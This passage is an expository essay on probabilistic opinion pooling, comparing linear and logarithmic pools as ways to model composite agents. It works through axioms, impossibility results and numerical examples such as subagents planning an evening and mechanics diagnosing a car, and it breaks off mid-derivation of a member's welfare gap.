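# When subagents with their own probabilities form a single agent, and what aggregation theory says about it

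## Agents as probability distributions, and two ways to average them

A composite agent is an agent whose parts are themselves agents. For example, a firm has departments with their own targets, and a person has competing drives. Sometimes the parts work together well enough that an outsider can attribute one set of opinions and aims to the whole, as when a firm signs a contract and keeps to it. At other times they conflict, as when two departments undercut each other's prices, or a person sets an alarm for six and then turns it off without getting up. The theory of composite agents studies what distinguishes these cases.

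Statisticians and philosophers have worked on part of this problem for decades under the name of opinion pooling, which means combining several people's probabilities into one set. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, apply it to a single person reconciling different "selves" that disagree about how safe mountaineering is. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, add the example of a company board, which outsiders treat as an agent when they ask whether it is liable for its actions.

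More recently, researchers in AI safety have wanted a theory with no fixed lowest or highest level. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit asked for a mathematics in which wholes and parts are objects of the same type. Richard Ngo asked for a "scale-free" theory, one that stays true whether it describes an inner drive, a person or a country. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) propose representing both wholes and parts as probability distributions over outcomes. An average of distributions is also a distribution, so a whole formed by averaging its parts has the same type as they do. It is still hard to determine when that average counts as an agent.

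### A distribution as a belief and as a goal

Suppose a person can spend a free evening in three ways: working until midnight, working for an hour and then resting, or resting from the start. An outcome distribution gives each of these a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. One part of the person, the ambitious one, has the distribution (0.64, 0.32, 0.04).

Those numbers can be read as beliefs or as goals. On the belief reading, this subagent forecasts with 64% confidence that the evening will go to work. On the goal reading, 0.64 is how strongly it favours work. The goal reading comes from active inference, a theory that grew out of neuroscience, in which an agent predicts the outcomes it tries to bring about and then acts to make the prediction come true. Lee and colleagues give the example of a fondness for cats. An agent with this fondness puts high probability on seeing itself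 pet a cat, and its actions are samples from that biased distribution.

Active inference keeps the two readings partly separate. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes an agent with two distributions over the same states. One represents what the agent expects to happen if it follows a given plan, and the other, the preference distribution, represents what should happen from the agent's point of view. The agent favours plans that bring the two close together. A "hard" goal puts nearly all the preferred probability on one state, while a "soft" goal spreads it over several. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents for each kind of goal to cross a three-by-three grid from corner to corner. With hard goals and a separate target for each step, all ten agents reached the far corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft goals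 and stepwise targets, the agents learned more slowly and still failed occasionally. A preference distribution can therefore serve as a goal, and how concentrated it is affects the agent's behaviour.

Using a single distribution to represent both forecasts and preferences is a stronger assumption. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, explains that it looks odd because many likely events are bad. Someone born into poverty may rightly expect to go without basic goods but does not want to. Gershman answers that equating the two is harmless as long as the theorist may choose the probabilities to fit the utilities, since the result is ordinary decision theory in different notation. The theorist loses that freedom once the probabilities must also be accurate forecasts.

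A change in the numbers has different effects on the two readings. If the numbers are beliefs and the ambitious subagent raises its probability of a restful evening from 0.04 to 0.25, it has changed its mind, but the evening goes as it would have anyway. The same change makes rest about six times as likely if the numbers govern what the person does. Lee and colleagues first give each member a probability distribution and a separate welfare function over outcomes. They then set the welfare function equal to the logarithm of the distribution, so from that step on the same numbers represent both what a member expects and what it wants.

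### Entropy, divergence and the log score

Three quantities do most of the work in this theory. All the figures below use natural logarithms.

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. Its formula is H(P) = −Σ P(o) log P(o), where the sum runs over all outcomes o. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.33.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly one distribution Q stands in for another distribution P:

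KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(o) log [P(o) / Q(o)].

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its value can depend on their order: it is 0.37 with the biased coin as P and the fair coin as Q, and 0.51 when they are swapped.

The log score grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave rain an 80% chance scores −0.22 if it rains and −1.61 if it stays dry. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, use the same quantity with its sign reversed and call it surprise. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 80%, reporting 80% gives an expected score of −0.50, while reporting 95% gives −0.64. The difference of 0.14 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the 80% forecast to the 95% one, and the expected score for reporting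 honestly is minus the entropy of the forecast.

### Utilities in, probabilities out

Lee and colleagues treat the log score as a utility, so an outcome to which a member gave probability P(o) is worth log P(o) to that member. They use the logarithm because language models are trained to increase the log-probability they give to the training text.

The softmax function runs the other way, from utilities to probabilities. It takes the exponential of each utility and divides by the total:

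P(o) = exp U(o) / Σ exp U(o′).

Softmax turns utilities of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the utilities are already logarithms of probabilities, it returns the original distribution. Adding ten to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged, since they depend only on the differences between utilities. Doubling every utility changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, whereas in standard expected-utility theory it is only a change of units and alters no choice. Under softmax, the scale of the utilities indicates how hard the goal is, and a member with a sharper distribution has more influence on any average of log utilities.

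Sajid and colleagues point out that matching a distribution differs from maximising a reward. A maximiser spends all its time in the best state, while a matcher spends time in each state in proportion to its preferred probability. If the ambitious subagent's evenings follow its own distribution, its expected log score is −0.78. If it works until midnight every evening, the score rises to −0.45. By its own utility, then, it would do better to always choose its favourite outcome than to follow its own distribution. The softmax distribution maximises expected utility plus entropy, which is 0 for the subagent's own distribution and −0.45 for working until midnight every evening.

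### The two pools

A pooling rule takes the members' distributions, usually with a weight for each, and returns one distribution. The weights β₁, …, βₙ are non-negative and sum to one. The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average, which Dietrich and List trace to Stone in 1961, or even to Laplace:

P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o).

The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric average. Geometric averages of probabilities seldom add up to one, so the rule divides by their total, Z:

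P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z.

A tired subagent has the mirror image of the ambitious subagent's distribution, (0.04, 0.32, 0.64), and the two have equal weight. The linear pool averages the two probabilities for each outcome. The logarithmic pool starts with the square root of their product, which gives √(0.64 × 0.04) = 0.16 for a night of work, 0.32 for the mixed evening and 0.16 for rest. These add up to 0.64, so dividing each by 0.64 gives the last row of the table.

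| | Work until midnight | An hour's work, then rest | Rest all evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious subagent | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Tired subagent | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Linear pool | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Both subagents give the mixed evening a probability of 0.32. The linear pool keeps it at 0.32, which makes it the least likely of the three outcomes. The logarithmic pool raises it to 0.5 because it is the only outcome to which neither subagent gives a very low probability.

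The linear and logarithmic rules sometimes agree. Dietrich and List describe a panel of three climate experts who put the chance of a certain amount of warming at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 0.5, and the logarithmic pool gives the same answer by symmetry. The rules diverge when a member is close to certain. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) pools a forecast of (0.001, 0.999) with one of (0.5, 0.5) and gets roughly (0.03, 0.97) from the logarithmic rule, whereas the linear rule would put the first outcome at about 0.25. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, place both rules in a continuous family of power means, with the linear pool at exponent one and the logarithmic pool as the limit when the exponent goes to zero. They add that no rule has won universal acceptance.

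### Where the two formulas come from

Each pool is the distribution that minimizes the weighted average divergence between itself and the members' distributions. The two pools differ in the order of the divergence's arguments.

Take first the distribution P that minimises Σ βᵢ KL(P‖Pᵢ), with the composite in front. Write Q for the logarithmic pool. Its logarithm is the weighted average of the members' logarithms minus log Z, and when Lee and colleagues substitute this into the sum, it collapses to

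Σ βᵢ KL(P‖Pᵢ) = KL(P‖Q) − log Z.

The term log Z does not depend on P, and a divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the best P is Q. The remaining term, −log Z, measures how far apart the members are. In the evening example it is −log 0.64, or 0.45.

With the members in front, the average divergence is Σ βᵢ KL(Pᵢ‖P), and the linear pool minimises it. The sum depends on P only through the expected log score of P when outcomes follow the linear pool, and it falls as that score rises. Expected log score is highest when the forecast matches the distribution of outcomes, so the best P is the linear pool itself. The evening example agrees with both results. With the composite in front, the average divergence is 0.45 for the logarithmic pool and 0.51 for the linear pool. With the members in front, it is 0.39 for the logarithmic pool and 0.32 for the linear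 pool.

An earlier paper, *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools*, paired the two rules with the two directions of the divergence. The labels for these directions differ between papers. Lee and colleagues call the divergence "forward" when the composite comes first, while *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026) calls the same expression "reverse".

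When the composite comes first in the KL divergence, the penalty is large for outcomes to which the composite assigns high probability but some member assigns almost none. When the members come first, the penalty is large for outcomes to which some member gives substantial probability but the composite gives very little. *And, Or, and the Two KL Projections* (Ortega, 2024) compares the linear pool to a logical "or", meaning that one of the members' hypotheses is true, each with a given probability. It compares the logarithmic pool to an "and", which treats the members as constraints that must all hold at once.

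These derivations do not prove that either rule is correct, because they leave open which measure to use. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) shows that squared Euclidean distance, a quite different measure, also leads to the linear pool. The paper suggests that a reason to prefer a measure is also a reason to prefer the pool it leads to, and vice versa.

For the logarithmic pool there is a second route, through utilities, and it carries more weight on the goal reading. Let the composite's utility be the weighted average of the members' utilities:

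U(o) = β₁ log P₁(o) + … + βₙ log Pₙ(o).

The exponential of a sum of logarithms is a product, so applying softmax gives the product of the Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ divided by its total over all outcomes, which is the logarithmic pool. The first route minimises a sum that equals minus the composite's expected utility minus its entropy. The logarithmic pool is therefore the distribution that maximises the members' average utility, in expectation, plus entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is.

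### Vetoes and dictators

If one member with positive weight gives an outcome probability zero, the logarithmic pool does too, because one factor in the product is zero. Lee and colleagues call this the veto effect and regard it as a merit because it lets every member block outcomes it finds unacceptable. Members of a linear pool have no such veto. If one of two equally weighted members gives an outcome probability zero and the other gives it 0.6, the pool gives it 0.3.

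A veto protects a minority if the distributions represent goals, but if they represent beliefs, it lets one mistaken expert rule out the truth for everybody, however much evidence the others have. The logarithmic pool is also undefined when every outcome gets zero from some member, because nothing remains to rescale. Koliander and colleagues note that authors usually define the pool only for distributions that are positive everywhere. Lee and colleagues assume the same throughout their theorems, which therefore allow strong discounts, like the fall from 0.25 to 0.03 in the forecasting example above, but not the absolute veto that they praise.

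The linear pool gives the same probabilities as drawing one member at random, with chances equal to the weights, and letting the outcome follow that member's distribution alone. Social choice theorists call this procedure random dictatorship. In the evening example, a coin toss gives the whole evening to either ambition or tiredness, so the compromise gains nothing from being tolerable to both. The linear pool seems far more sensible when the distributions represent beliefs. If exactly one of several models is right, and the weights are the chances of each being the right one, then, as Koliander and colleagues explain, the linear pool is the overall probability of each outcome, and a forecaster could hardly use anything else.

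### Three things "coherent" can mean

The weakest demand on a composite agent is consistency, which means having a single distribution whose probabilities are non-negative and sum to one. Elkin and Pettigrew call the corresponding demand on a person's degrees of belief a fundamental tenet of Bayesian epistemology. Both pools meet the demand for any group of positive distributions, so meeting it doesn't show that the group forms an agent. Pooling the opinions of five strangers, for example, gives a valid distribution that belongs to no agent. A dictatorship, in which one member has all the weight, also meets the demand.

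A stronger requirement is that every member gains by belonging to the group. Lee and colleagues measure this by the welfare gap, which is a member's expected log score when outcomes follow the pool minus its expected log score when they follow its own distribution. They call a group strictly unanimous only if every member's gap is above zero. The evening example fails this test because each subagent's expected log score falls from −0.78 to −1.49 under the logarithmic pool, even though the pool is consistent and favours the obvious compromise. On the goal reading, both subagents would rather decide the evening alone, and a composite whose parts would all prefer to leave is at least fragile. On the belief reading, the fall is harder to interpret, because pooling beliefs does not change what happens that evening.

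The remaining requirement is that the composite choose as a single expected-utility maximiser would. Averaging log utilities gives it a utility function to maximise, and in the example the mixed evening scores highest. Random dictatorship fits this requirement badly, because a lottery's expected utility is an average over its prizes and cannot exceed the utility of the best one. A maximiser therefore never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. The logarithmic pool does not automatically meet the requirement either. A composite that acts by sampling from the pool, as Lee and colleagues describe agents acting, works until midnight one evening in four, although its own utility function ranks the mixed evening higher. To behave as a maximiser, it would have to choose the mixed evening every time.

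## Choosing the averaging rule: what the axioms allow

Both pools combine any group of positive distributions into a consistent distribution, so we can't use consistency to choose between them. Statisticians and philosophers have mostly approached the choice through axioms, listing properties that a good pooling rule should have and then working out which rules have them. A property is easier to judge than a whole formula, but very few of the attractive properties are compatible with each other.

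A pooling rule F combines the distributions P₁, …, Pₙ into a single distribution, written F(P₁, …, Pₙ). An event A, such as "some rest this evening", is a set of outcomes, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities.

### Five properties

**Event-wise independence** holds if the pool's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that same event. For each event A there is then a function D_A with

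F(P₁, …, Pₙ)(A) = D_A(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A)).

The linear pool has this property because it averages the members' probabilities event by event. The logarithmic pool lacks it because its rescaling step makes the probability of each outcome depend on the members' probabilities for the other outcomes. In the evening example, both subagents give the mixed evening 0.32, and their logarithmic pool gives it 0.50. If both had instead held the distribution (0.34, 0.32, 0.34), which also gives the mixed evening 0.32, the pool would have given it 0.32.

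**Marginalisation** holds if merging outcomes before or after pooling makes no difference. If m merges some outcomes into one by adding up their probabilities, the condition is

F(mP₁, …, mPₙ) = mF(P₁, …, Pₙ).

McConway proved in 1981 that this is equivalent to event-wise independence. Dietrich and List give a practical reason to want independence. With it, whoever sets the group's agenda cannot shift the group's probability of snow by adding a question about hail.

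**Preservation of unanimity** means that if all members hold the distribution P, the group does too, so F(P, …, P) = P. Both pools satisfy this. A stronger, local version requires that if every member gives an event A the probability x, the pool does too. The linear pool satisfies the local version, but the logarithmic pool doesn't, as the rise from 0.32 to 0.50 shows.

**External Bayesianity** concerns learning. Let L(o) be the probability of seeing some piece of evidence if the outcome is o. By Bayes' rule, someone who sees the evidence multiplies each probability by L(o) and rescales:

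Pᴸ(o) = P(o)L(o) / Σ P(o′)L(o′).

A rule is externally Bayesian if pooling the updated members gives the same result as updating the pool:

F(P₁ᴸ, …, Pₙᴸ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)ᴸ.

Madansky proposed the condition in 1964. *Externally Bayesian Groups* motivates it with the idea that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian.

The remaining property, **preservation of independence**, requires that if every member judges two events A and B to be independent, meaning Pᵢ(A and B) = Pᵢ(A)Pᵢ(B), then the pooled probabilities satisfy the same equation.

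### Why event-wise independence leads to a plain average

Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved the central result about the linear pool. If there are at least three outcomes and the rule accepts every possible combination of distributions, the only rules that satisfy both event-wise independence and preservation of unanimity are linear pools with fixed weights. This is surprising because event-wise independence seems to allow a different function D_A, of almost any shape, for every event.

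The proof first shows that all these functions are the same. Suppose every member gives outcome b a probability of zero. If the members also agreed on everything else, the pool would give b zero. Under event-wise independence, the pool's probability for b depends only on the members' probabilities for b, so the pool gives b zero even if they disagree elsewhere. Each member now gives a the same probability as "a or b", and so does the pool. The function for a therefore equals the function for "a or b". Swapping a and b in the argument shows that the function for b equals it too. The argument needs a third outcome to hold the rest of the probability.

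That leaves a single function D. Let x, y and z be the lists of the members' probabilities for three outcomes that exhaust the possibilities. The pool's probabilities must sum to one, so

D(x) + D(y) + D(z) = 1.

If every member gives the second outcome zero, this becomes D(x) + D(1 − x) = 1. Since z = 1 − (x + y), it follows that D(z) = 1 − D(x + y), and substituting this into the equation above gives

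D(x) + D(y) = D(x + y).

This is Cauchy's functional equation. Its only solutions with values between zero and one are weighted sums, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The weights sum to one because the rule preserves unanimity.

The argument requires at least three outcomes. With only two, a member's probability for one outcome fixes its probability for the other, so even the logarithmic pool is event-wise independent. With three or more, the theorem also rules out varying a member's weight by question, which a chair might sensibly want to do. A climate panel cannot give its oceanographer more weight on questions about the sea than on other questions, because the resulting probabilities may not sum to one.

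Event-wise independence looks less natural for composite events. Dietrich and List ask why the group's probability for "snow or wind" should ignore what members think about snow and about wind. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (2014), they therefore let a group leave such composites off its agenda. The agenda only has to contain the negation of each of its events, so it can include a blizzard and a rise in interest rates without including "a blizzard or a rise in interest rates".

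Linearity often survives this change, on conditions that depend on how strictly the rule must respect shared certainty:

- The strictest requirement is that the pool never exclude a certainty that all members might privately share, even about an event off the agenda. Together with event-wise independence, this forces linearity on any agenda that has more than four events (leaving out the impossible and the certain one) and is not "nested". A nested agenda is a chain of events, each contained in the next, together with their negations.
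- A weaker requirement protects only certainties about one agenda event given another. Linearity then follows if the agenda, again with more than four such events, contains three or more events that cannot all be true together although any smaller selection of them can.
- The weakest requirement is that the pool be certain of any agenda event of which every member is certain. Linearity then follows if some events on the agenda divide the possibilities into at least three parts and a chain of conditional entailments leads from any event to any other.

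If the agenda contains every event, each of these conditions holds exactly when there are at least three outcomes. An agenda of three logically unrelated events and their negations meets only the first condition, so either of the weaker requirements allows a non-linear rule for it.

Dietrich and List also compare their results with Arrow's theorem on voting. If members may answer only yes or no, similar axioms lead to a dictatorship, because an average of ones and zeros is usually neither one nor zero. Probabilities allow compromise because an average of probabilities is still a probability. In a companion paper, Dietrich and List (2013) propose pooling the basic events first and letting the results constrain the probabilities of other events. Under various assumptions, this again leads to linear pooling, but only for the basic events.

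### Two mechanics and a pair of headlights

Suppose a car will not start, and the cause is the battery, the starter motor or the fuel pump. Two mechanics, whose opinions are weighted equally, disagree about which. They switch on the headlights, which shine brightly. They agree that the probability of bright headlights is 0.2 if the battery is at fault and 0.8 otherwise.

| | Battery | Starter motor | Fuel pump |
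|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanic, before | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second mechanic, before | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Either pool, before | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First mechanic, after | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second mechanic, after | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Either pool, formed before and then updated | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Logarithmic pool of the updated mechanics | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Linear pool of the updated mechanics, equal weights | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

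The linear and logarithmic pools happen to give the same probabilities before the test. After the test, the logarithmic pool gives the battery a probability of 0.20 whether the mechanics pool first or update first, but the linear pool gives 0.20 if they pool first and 0.28 if they update first.

The logarithmic pool always commutes with updating in this way. Evidence multiplies each member's probability by L(o), and the pool raises this factor to the power of the member's weight. Because the weights sum to one, the pooled probability is also multiplied by L(o). On the goal reading, updating adds log L(o) to every member's utility, up to a constant. External Bayesianity then means that if a consideration shifts every member's utility equally, it shifts the composite's utility by the same amount.

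Madansky showed that, with the linear pool, pooling and then updating on evidence rarely gives the same result as updating and then pooling. In Elkin and Pettigrew's statement of the theorem for two members, the two orders give an event the same probability only if one member has all the weight, the members gave the evidence the same probability beforehand, or they give the event the same probability after updating on the evidence.

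The order can matter in practice. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine a company board that is liable for an injury if its collective probability of the injury was above a threshold. If the two orders gave, say, 0.20 and 0.28, and the threshold lay between them, the board's liability would depend on which order was used. Dietrich and List point out that someone could steer the group by choosing when to disclose a piece of evidence.

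### Rescuing the linear pool

The linear pool does commute with updating if its weights change too. Raiffa showed in 1968 that each weight must be multiplied by the probability that the member gave to the evidence, and the weights then rescaled. With evidence E and two members P and Q, who start with weights λ and 1 − λ, the new weight of P is

λ′ = λP(E) / [λP(E) + (1 − λ)Q(E)].

The first mechanic gave bright headlights a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the second gave them 0.68. Their weights, initially equal, become 0.32 and 0.68. The linear pool's new probability for the battery is 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.06, or 0.20, the same as when pooling first and then updating.

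This is Bayes' rule applied to the members themselves. If the weights are the chances that each member has the right model, a member who expected the evidence deserves more weight after it arrives. Romeijn also interprets the weights as beliefs in *An interpretation of weights in linear opinion pooling*, whereas philosophers have usually treated them as a measure of trust, set from outside.

Elkin and Pettigrew go further and question whether fixed weights are desirable at all. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert about horses, but Daniel thought it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday's race and Fang thought it very unlikely. The newspaper then reports that Sugar won. Daniel now has the better record, so it seems right to give Daniel's opinion more weight in predicting today's race. The logarithmic pool with fixed weights leaves Daniel's weight unchanged.

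When a composite agent reweights its members by P(E), the probability each gave to the evidence, its current weights depend on all the evidence so far. An observer can therefore no longer work out the composite's opinion from the members' present distributions and original weights. Reweighting also makes less sense if the distributions represent goals. P(E) then measures how strongly a member favoured the outcomes that the evidence points to, so a drive would gain influence whenever events matched its goals. Some people may work this way, but that is no reason to think the drive should have more influence.

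### Which rules commute with updating

*A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) showed that the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian rule when members agree on the likelihood of the data and certain regularity conditions hold. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) described all the externally Bayesian rules, including those that are not logarithmic pools, and gave conditions under which the pool must be a geometric average.

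The additional rules are geometric averages whose weights depend on the members' distributions. Such a rule can weight the two mechanics equally and another pair unequally, as long as the weights stay the same whenever shared evidence turns one combination of distributions into another. Dietrich and List consider the conditions that exclude these rules technical and not compelling in themselves. In 2014 they concluded that the logarithmic pool still lacked a fully convincing axiomatic basis.

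Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, closes much of this gap by letting evidence rule outcomes out completely, which the older framework did not allow. The theorem assumes at least three outcomes, at least one of which every member considers possible. It also requires two mild conditions, that the pool varies continuously with the members' probabilities and that it treats all outcomes as equally likely when every member does. The only rules that then commute with all shared evidence are the logarithmic pools with fixed weights that sum to one.

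Without the condition that some outcome is jointly possible, the rule must also handle members who between them rule out every outcome, and then only dictatorships satisfy the other conditions.

### Judgements of independence

Neither pool always preserves independence, the fifth property. Suppose one gardener gives each of two seedlings a 0.9 chance of surviving the winter, another gives each a 0.1 chance, and both consider the two survivals independent. An equally weighted linear pool gives each seedling a 0.5 chance of surviving, but it gives a 0.41 chance that both survive, rather than the 0.25 that independence requires. Under the pooled probabilities, one seedling's survival is therefore evidence about the other's, although neither gardener considers it so.

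Under Raiffa's formula, if the first seedling survives, the optimistic gardener's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises the second seedling's chance of survival to 0.82. This new dependence between the seedlings is reasonable for someone who is unsure which gardener to believe.

The logarithmic pool does better here because it gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, which preserves independence. It always preserves independence when the only outcomes are the four combinations of two events, because a geometric average of products is a product. It can fail to do so when the outcomes are divided more finely. Suppose both gardeners give each combination 0.25 but split the case in which both seedlings survive into early and late flowering. One gives early flowering 0.20 and late flowering 0.05, and the other gives the reverse. The logarithmic pool then gives joint survival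 a probability of 0.21 and the other three combinations 0.26 each. Each seedling's chance of surviving is 0.47, so independence would require the probability of joint survival to be 0.22.

Wagner showed in 1984 that event-wise independent rules do not preserve independence, apart from degenerate ones such as dictatorships. Genest and Wagner extended this result considerably in 1987. According to Dietrich and List, the extended result covers every linear, logarithmic and multiplicative pool that is not a dictatorship.

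Dietrich and List doubt that preserving independence matters much in general. Two events may be independent under every member's probabilities by accident, and a group has little reason to preserve an accident. They would preserve only the independence that comes from causal structure. Failing to preserve that could still harm a composite agent, because it would draw conclusions about one mechanism from observing another even when all its members know the two are causally separate.

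### No rule has everything

With three or more outcomes, only linear pools satisfy both event-wise independence and preservation of unanimity. Madansky's theorem shows that, with fixed weights, the only linear pools that commute with updating are dictatorships. Dictatorships are therefore the only rules that combine event-wise independence, preservation of unanimity and external Bayesianity. A dictatorship has all five properties, but only because it ignores everyone except the dictator. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that this is sometimes acceptable, as when the head of an intelligence service has read every report and each officer has read only a few.

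A composite agent therefore cannot satisfy all the axioms. If it pools linearly with fixed weights, its opinions depend on whether its members update on evidence before or after their probabilities are pooled. An observer who modelled it as a single Bayesian learner would mispredict its opinions after the first surprising piece of evidence.

An agent that pools logarithmically learns consistently, but its opinions depend on how finely one describes the world. Suppose the ambitious and tired subagents consider only whether the evening will be mixed or not. Both give "mixed" a probability of 0.32, so the pooled probability is also 0.32. If they split "not mixed" into working until midnight and resting all evening, the pooled probability of a mixed evening rises to 0.50. Elkin and Pettigrew give a milder example, in which two people agree that the chance of no rain is one half but disagree about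 whether any rain would be light or heavy. Pooling over all three possibilities raises the chance of no rain to 0.52.

The shift always comes from disagreement about what happens inside a broad outcome, which lowers the logarithmic pool's total for that outcome relative to the rest. If the members agree on the relative probabilities inside it, merging causes no shift. The two mechanics consider the starter motor and the fuel pump equally likely to be at fault, so merging these into "not the battery" leaves the battery at 0.50.

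Someone who says that a logarithmic composite gives an outcome a 50% chance must therefore say which finer outcomes the members were pooled over. Whether this is a defect depends on whether the members' probabilities represent beliefs or drives. Two forecasters who agree on the chance of a dry day have no obvious reason to change it because they disagree about the chance of drizzle. But two drives that conflict over how to spend an extreme evening do have a reason to settle on the evening that both can tolerate.

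### Shared and private information

The case for external Bayesianity assumes that every member receives the new evidence. Dietrich and List argue that the right rule depends on whether they all do. If the members have shared all their information and still disagree, they differ only in how they interpret it, and the logarithmic pool is appropriate. If each has private information, the group knows more than any one member and should often be more confident than all of them.

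Elkin and Pettigrew recall David Christensen's example of a doctor who is 97% confident in a dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. This should make the first doctor more confident, but both the linear and the logarithmic pool give a figure between 96% and 97%. If the doctors started from even odds and then saw independent evidence, their odds of about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1 multiply to 776 to 1, or 99.9%. This is multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the members' distributions, each with an exponent of one, and rescales the result. If the members started from a shared, non-uniform prior, the rule needs a further factor to avoid counting that prior several times.

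Dietrich works out which geometric weights are possible for each way of learning. Evidence may be an event, which rules out some of the group's outcomes and leaves the rest untouched, or it may only make some outcomes more likely than others, as the headlights did.

| Who learns the evidence | It rules outcomes out | It shifts their likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| Every member | At least one weight above zero | Weights sum to one |
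| One member | All weights above zero | Every weight equals one |
| Any subset of members | All weights above zero | No rule works |

The table follows from the powers in the formula. When evidence only rules outcomes out, the factor L(o) is zero or one, and any positive power leaves it unchanged. Other likelihoods change when raised to a power other than one, so the powers must add up to one if everyone learns the evidence, and a member's power must be one if only that member learns it. A group of two or more cannot meet both conditions.

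Dietrich suggests that such a group may have too narrow a set of outcomes. If the mechanics had held probabilities for every combination, such as "dead battery and bright headlights", the test would have ruled out some combinations, and any positive weights would have worked. But real groups seldom hold probabilities for so many outcomes, and a composite agent may have probabilities for far fewer things than its members can observe.

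Another approach, which philosophers call supra-Bayesianism, is to treat a colleague's stated opinion as evidence and update on it by Bayes' rule. With a common prior, the linear pool can match the Bayesian answer only in trivial cases. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2020) prove that the logarithmic (or geometric) pool can match it in non-trivial cases, and that under certain assumptions the rules that match it are exactly the geometric ones. This supports the logarithmic pool as a way for one person to learn from others. It gives weaker support for using the pool to describe a composite agent because, as Dietrich objects, the supra-Bayesian answer is the opinion of an outside planner, not of the group.

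Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Jeffrey Pooling* also defends multiplicative pooling, which it calls "upco". When someone consults several peers in turn and lets each revised opinion spread to related beliefs, upco is the only standard rule that guarantees the order of consultation makes no difference.

The linear pool can still be useful when information is partly shared and partly private, as it is in many groups. *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools* (1991) studies people with a common prior and different data. For data that are not independent given the truth, it derives the linear pool weights that minimize the losses from the resulting decisions.

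### Keeping several distributions, or choosing one

Dropping the requirement of a single distribution also avoids the impossibility. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, let a group's opinion be a set of distributions, such as all the linear pools of its members with every choice of weights. This set is externally Bayesian because updating changes the weights of each linear pool by Raiffa's formula, and the set already contains every choice of weights. It also satisfies a version of event-wise independence adapted to sets.

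The drawback is that the group's answer may give very little information. If one member reports a probability of 0.01 and another 0.99, the group's answer is the whole range between them, and no weight can reduce the influence of an extreme member. Without a further rule, a set of distributions also does not determine how often a composite agent will take each action.

Many forecasters use the linear pool despite its faults. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* calls it the most common method across fields such as meteorology, economics and medical diagnosis. The linear pool often beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit past data. This is good evidence about combining forecasts, but it has little bearing on how drives or departments combine into an agent.

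Lee and colleagues choose the logarithmic pool for reasons outside this debate. They use log-probabilities as utilities, and a weighted sum of utilities is the standard way to aggregate welfare in economics. The choice also suits the neural networks they want to describe. Most such networks compute a score for each possible output and turn the scores into probabilities with softmax, so adding score contributions from several components amounts to logarithmic pooling. The outcomes can be the tokens in a language model's vocabulary, the pieces of text from which it chooses at each step, which gives a fixed list of finest outcomes for a single step. For broader outcomes, such as whether a reply is honest, the pool's probability still depends on whether one combines the members' probabilities before or after grouping the possible replies.

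## Two outcomes, or a plain average: some member always loses

A pooling rule can satisfy attractive axioms and still leave every member worse off. Lee and colleagues therefore test each member separately, using the welfare gap. For a member with distribution Pᵢ in a group whose pool is P, it is

Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o).

The first sum is the member's expected log score in the group, and the second is its expected log score on its own. A member belongs willingly if its gap is zero or more, and strict unanimity requires every member's gap to be above zero.

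Groups often fail this test. If there are only two possible outcomes, or if the group uses the linear pool, at least one member loses unless all the members are identical.

### What makes the gap positive

Let Qᵢ(o) = P(o)/Pᵢ(o), the factor by which pooling raises or lowers the probability of an outcome. The average of Qᵢ under the member's own distribution is one, because the pool's probabilities sum to one. The member's expected welfare under the pool is the average of Qᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o) under its own distribution, so the gap is a covariance:

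Δᵢ = Cov(log Pᵢ, Qᵢ), taken under Pᵢ.

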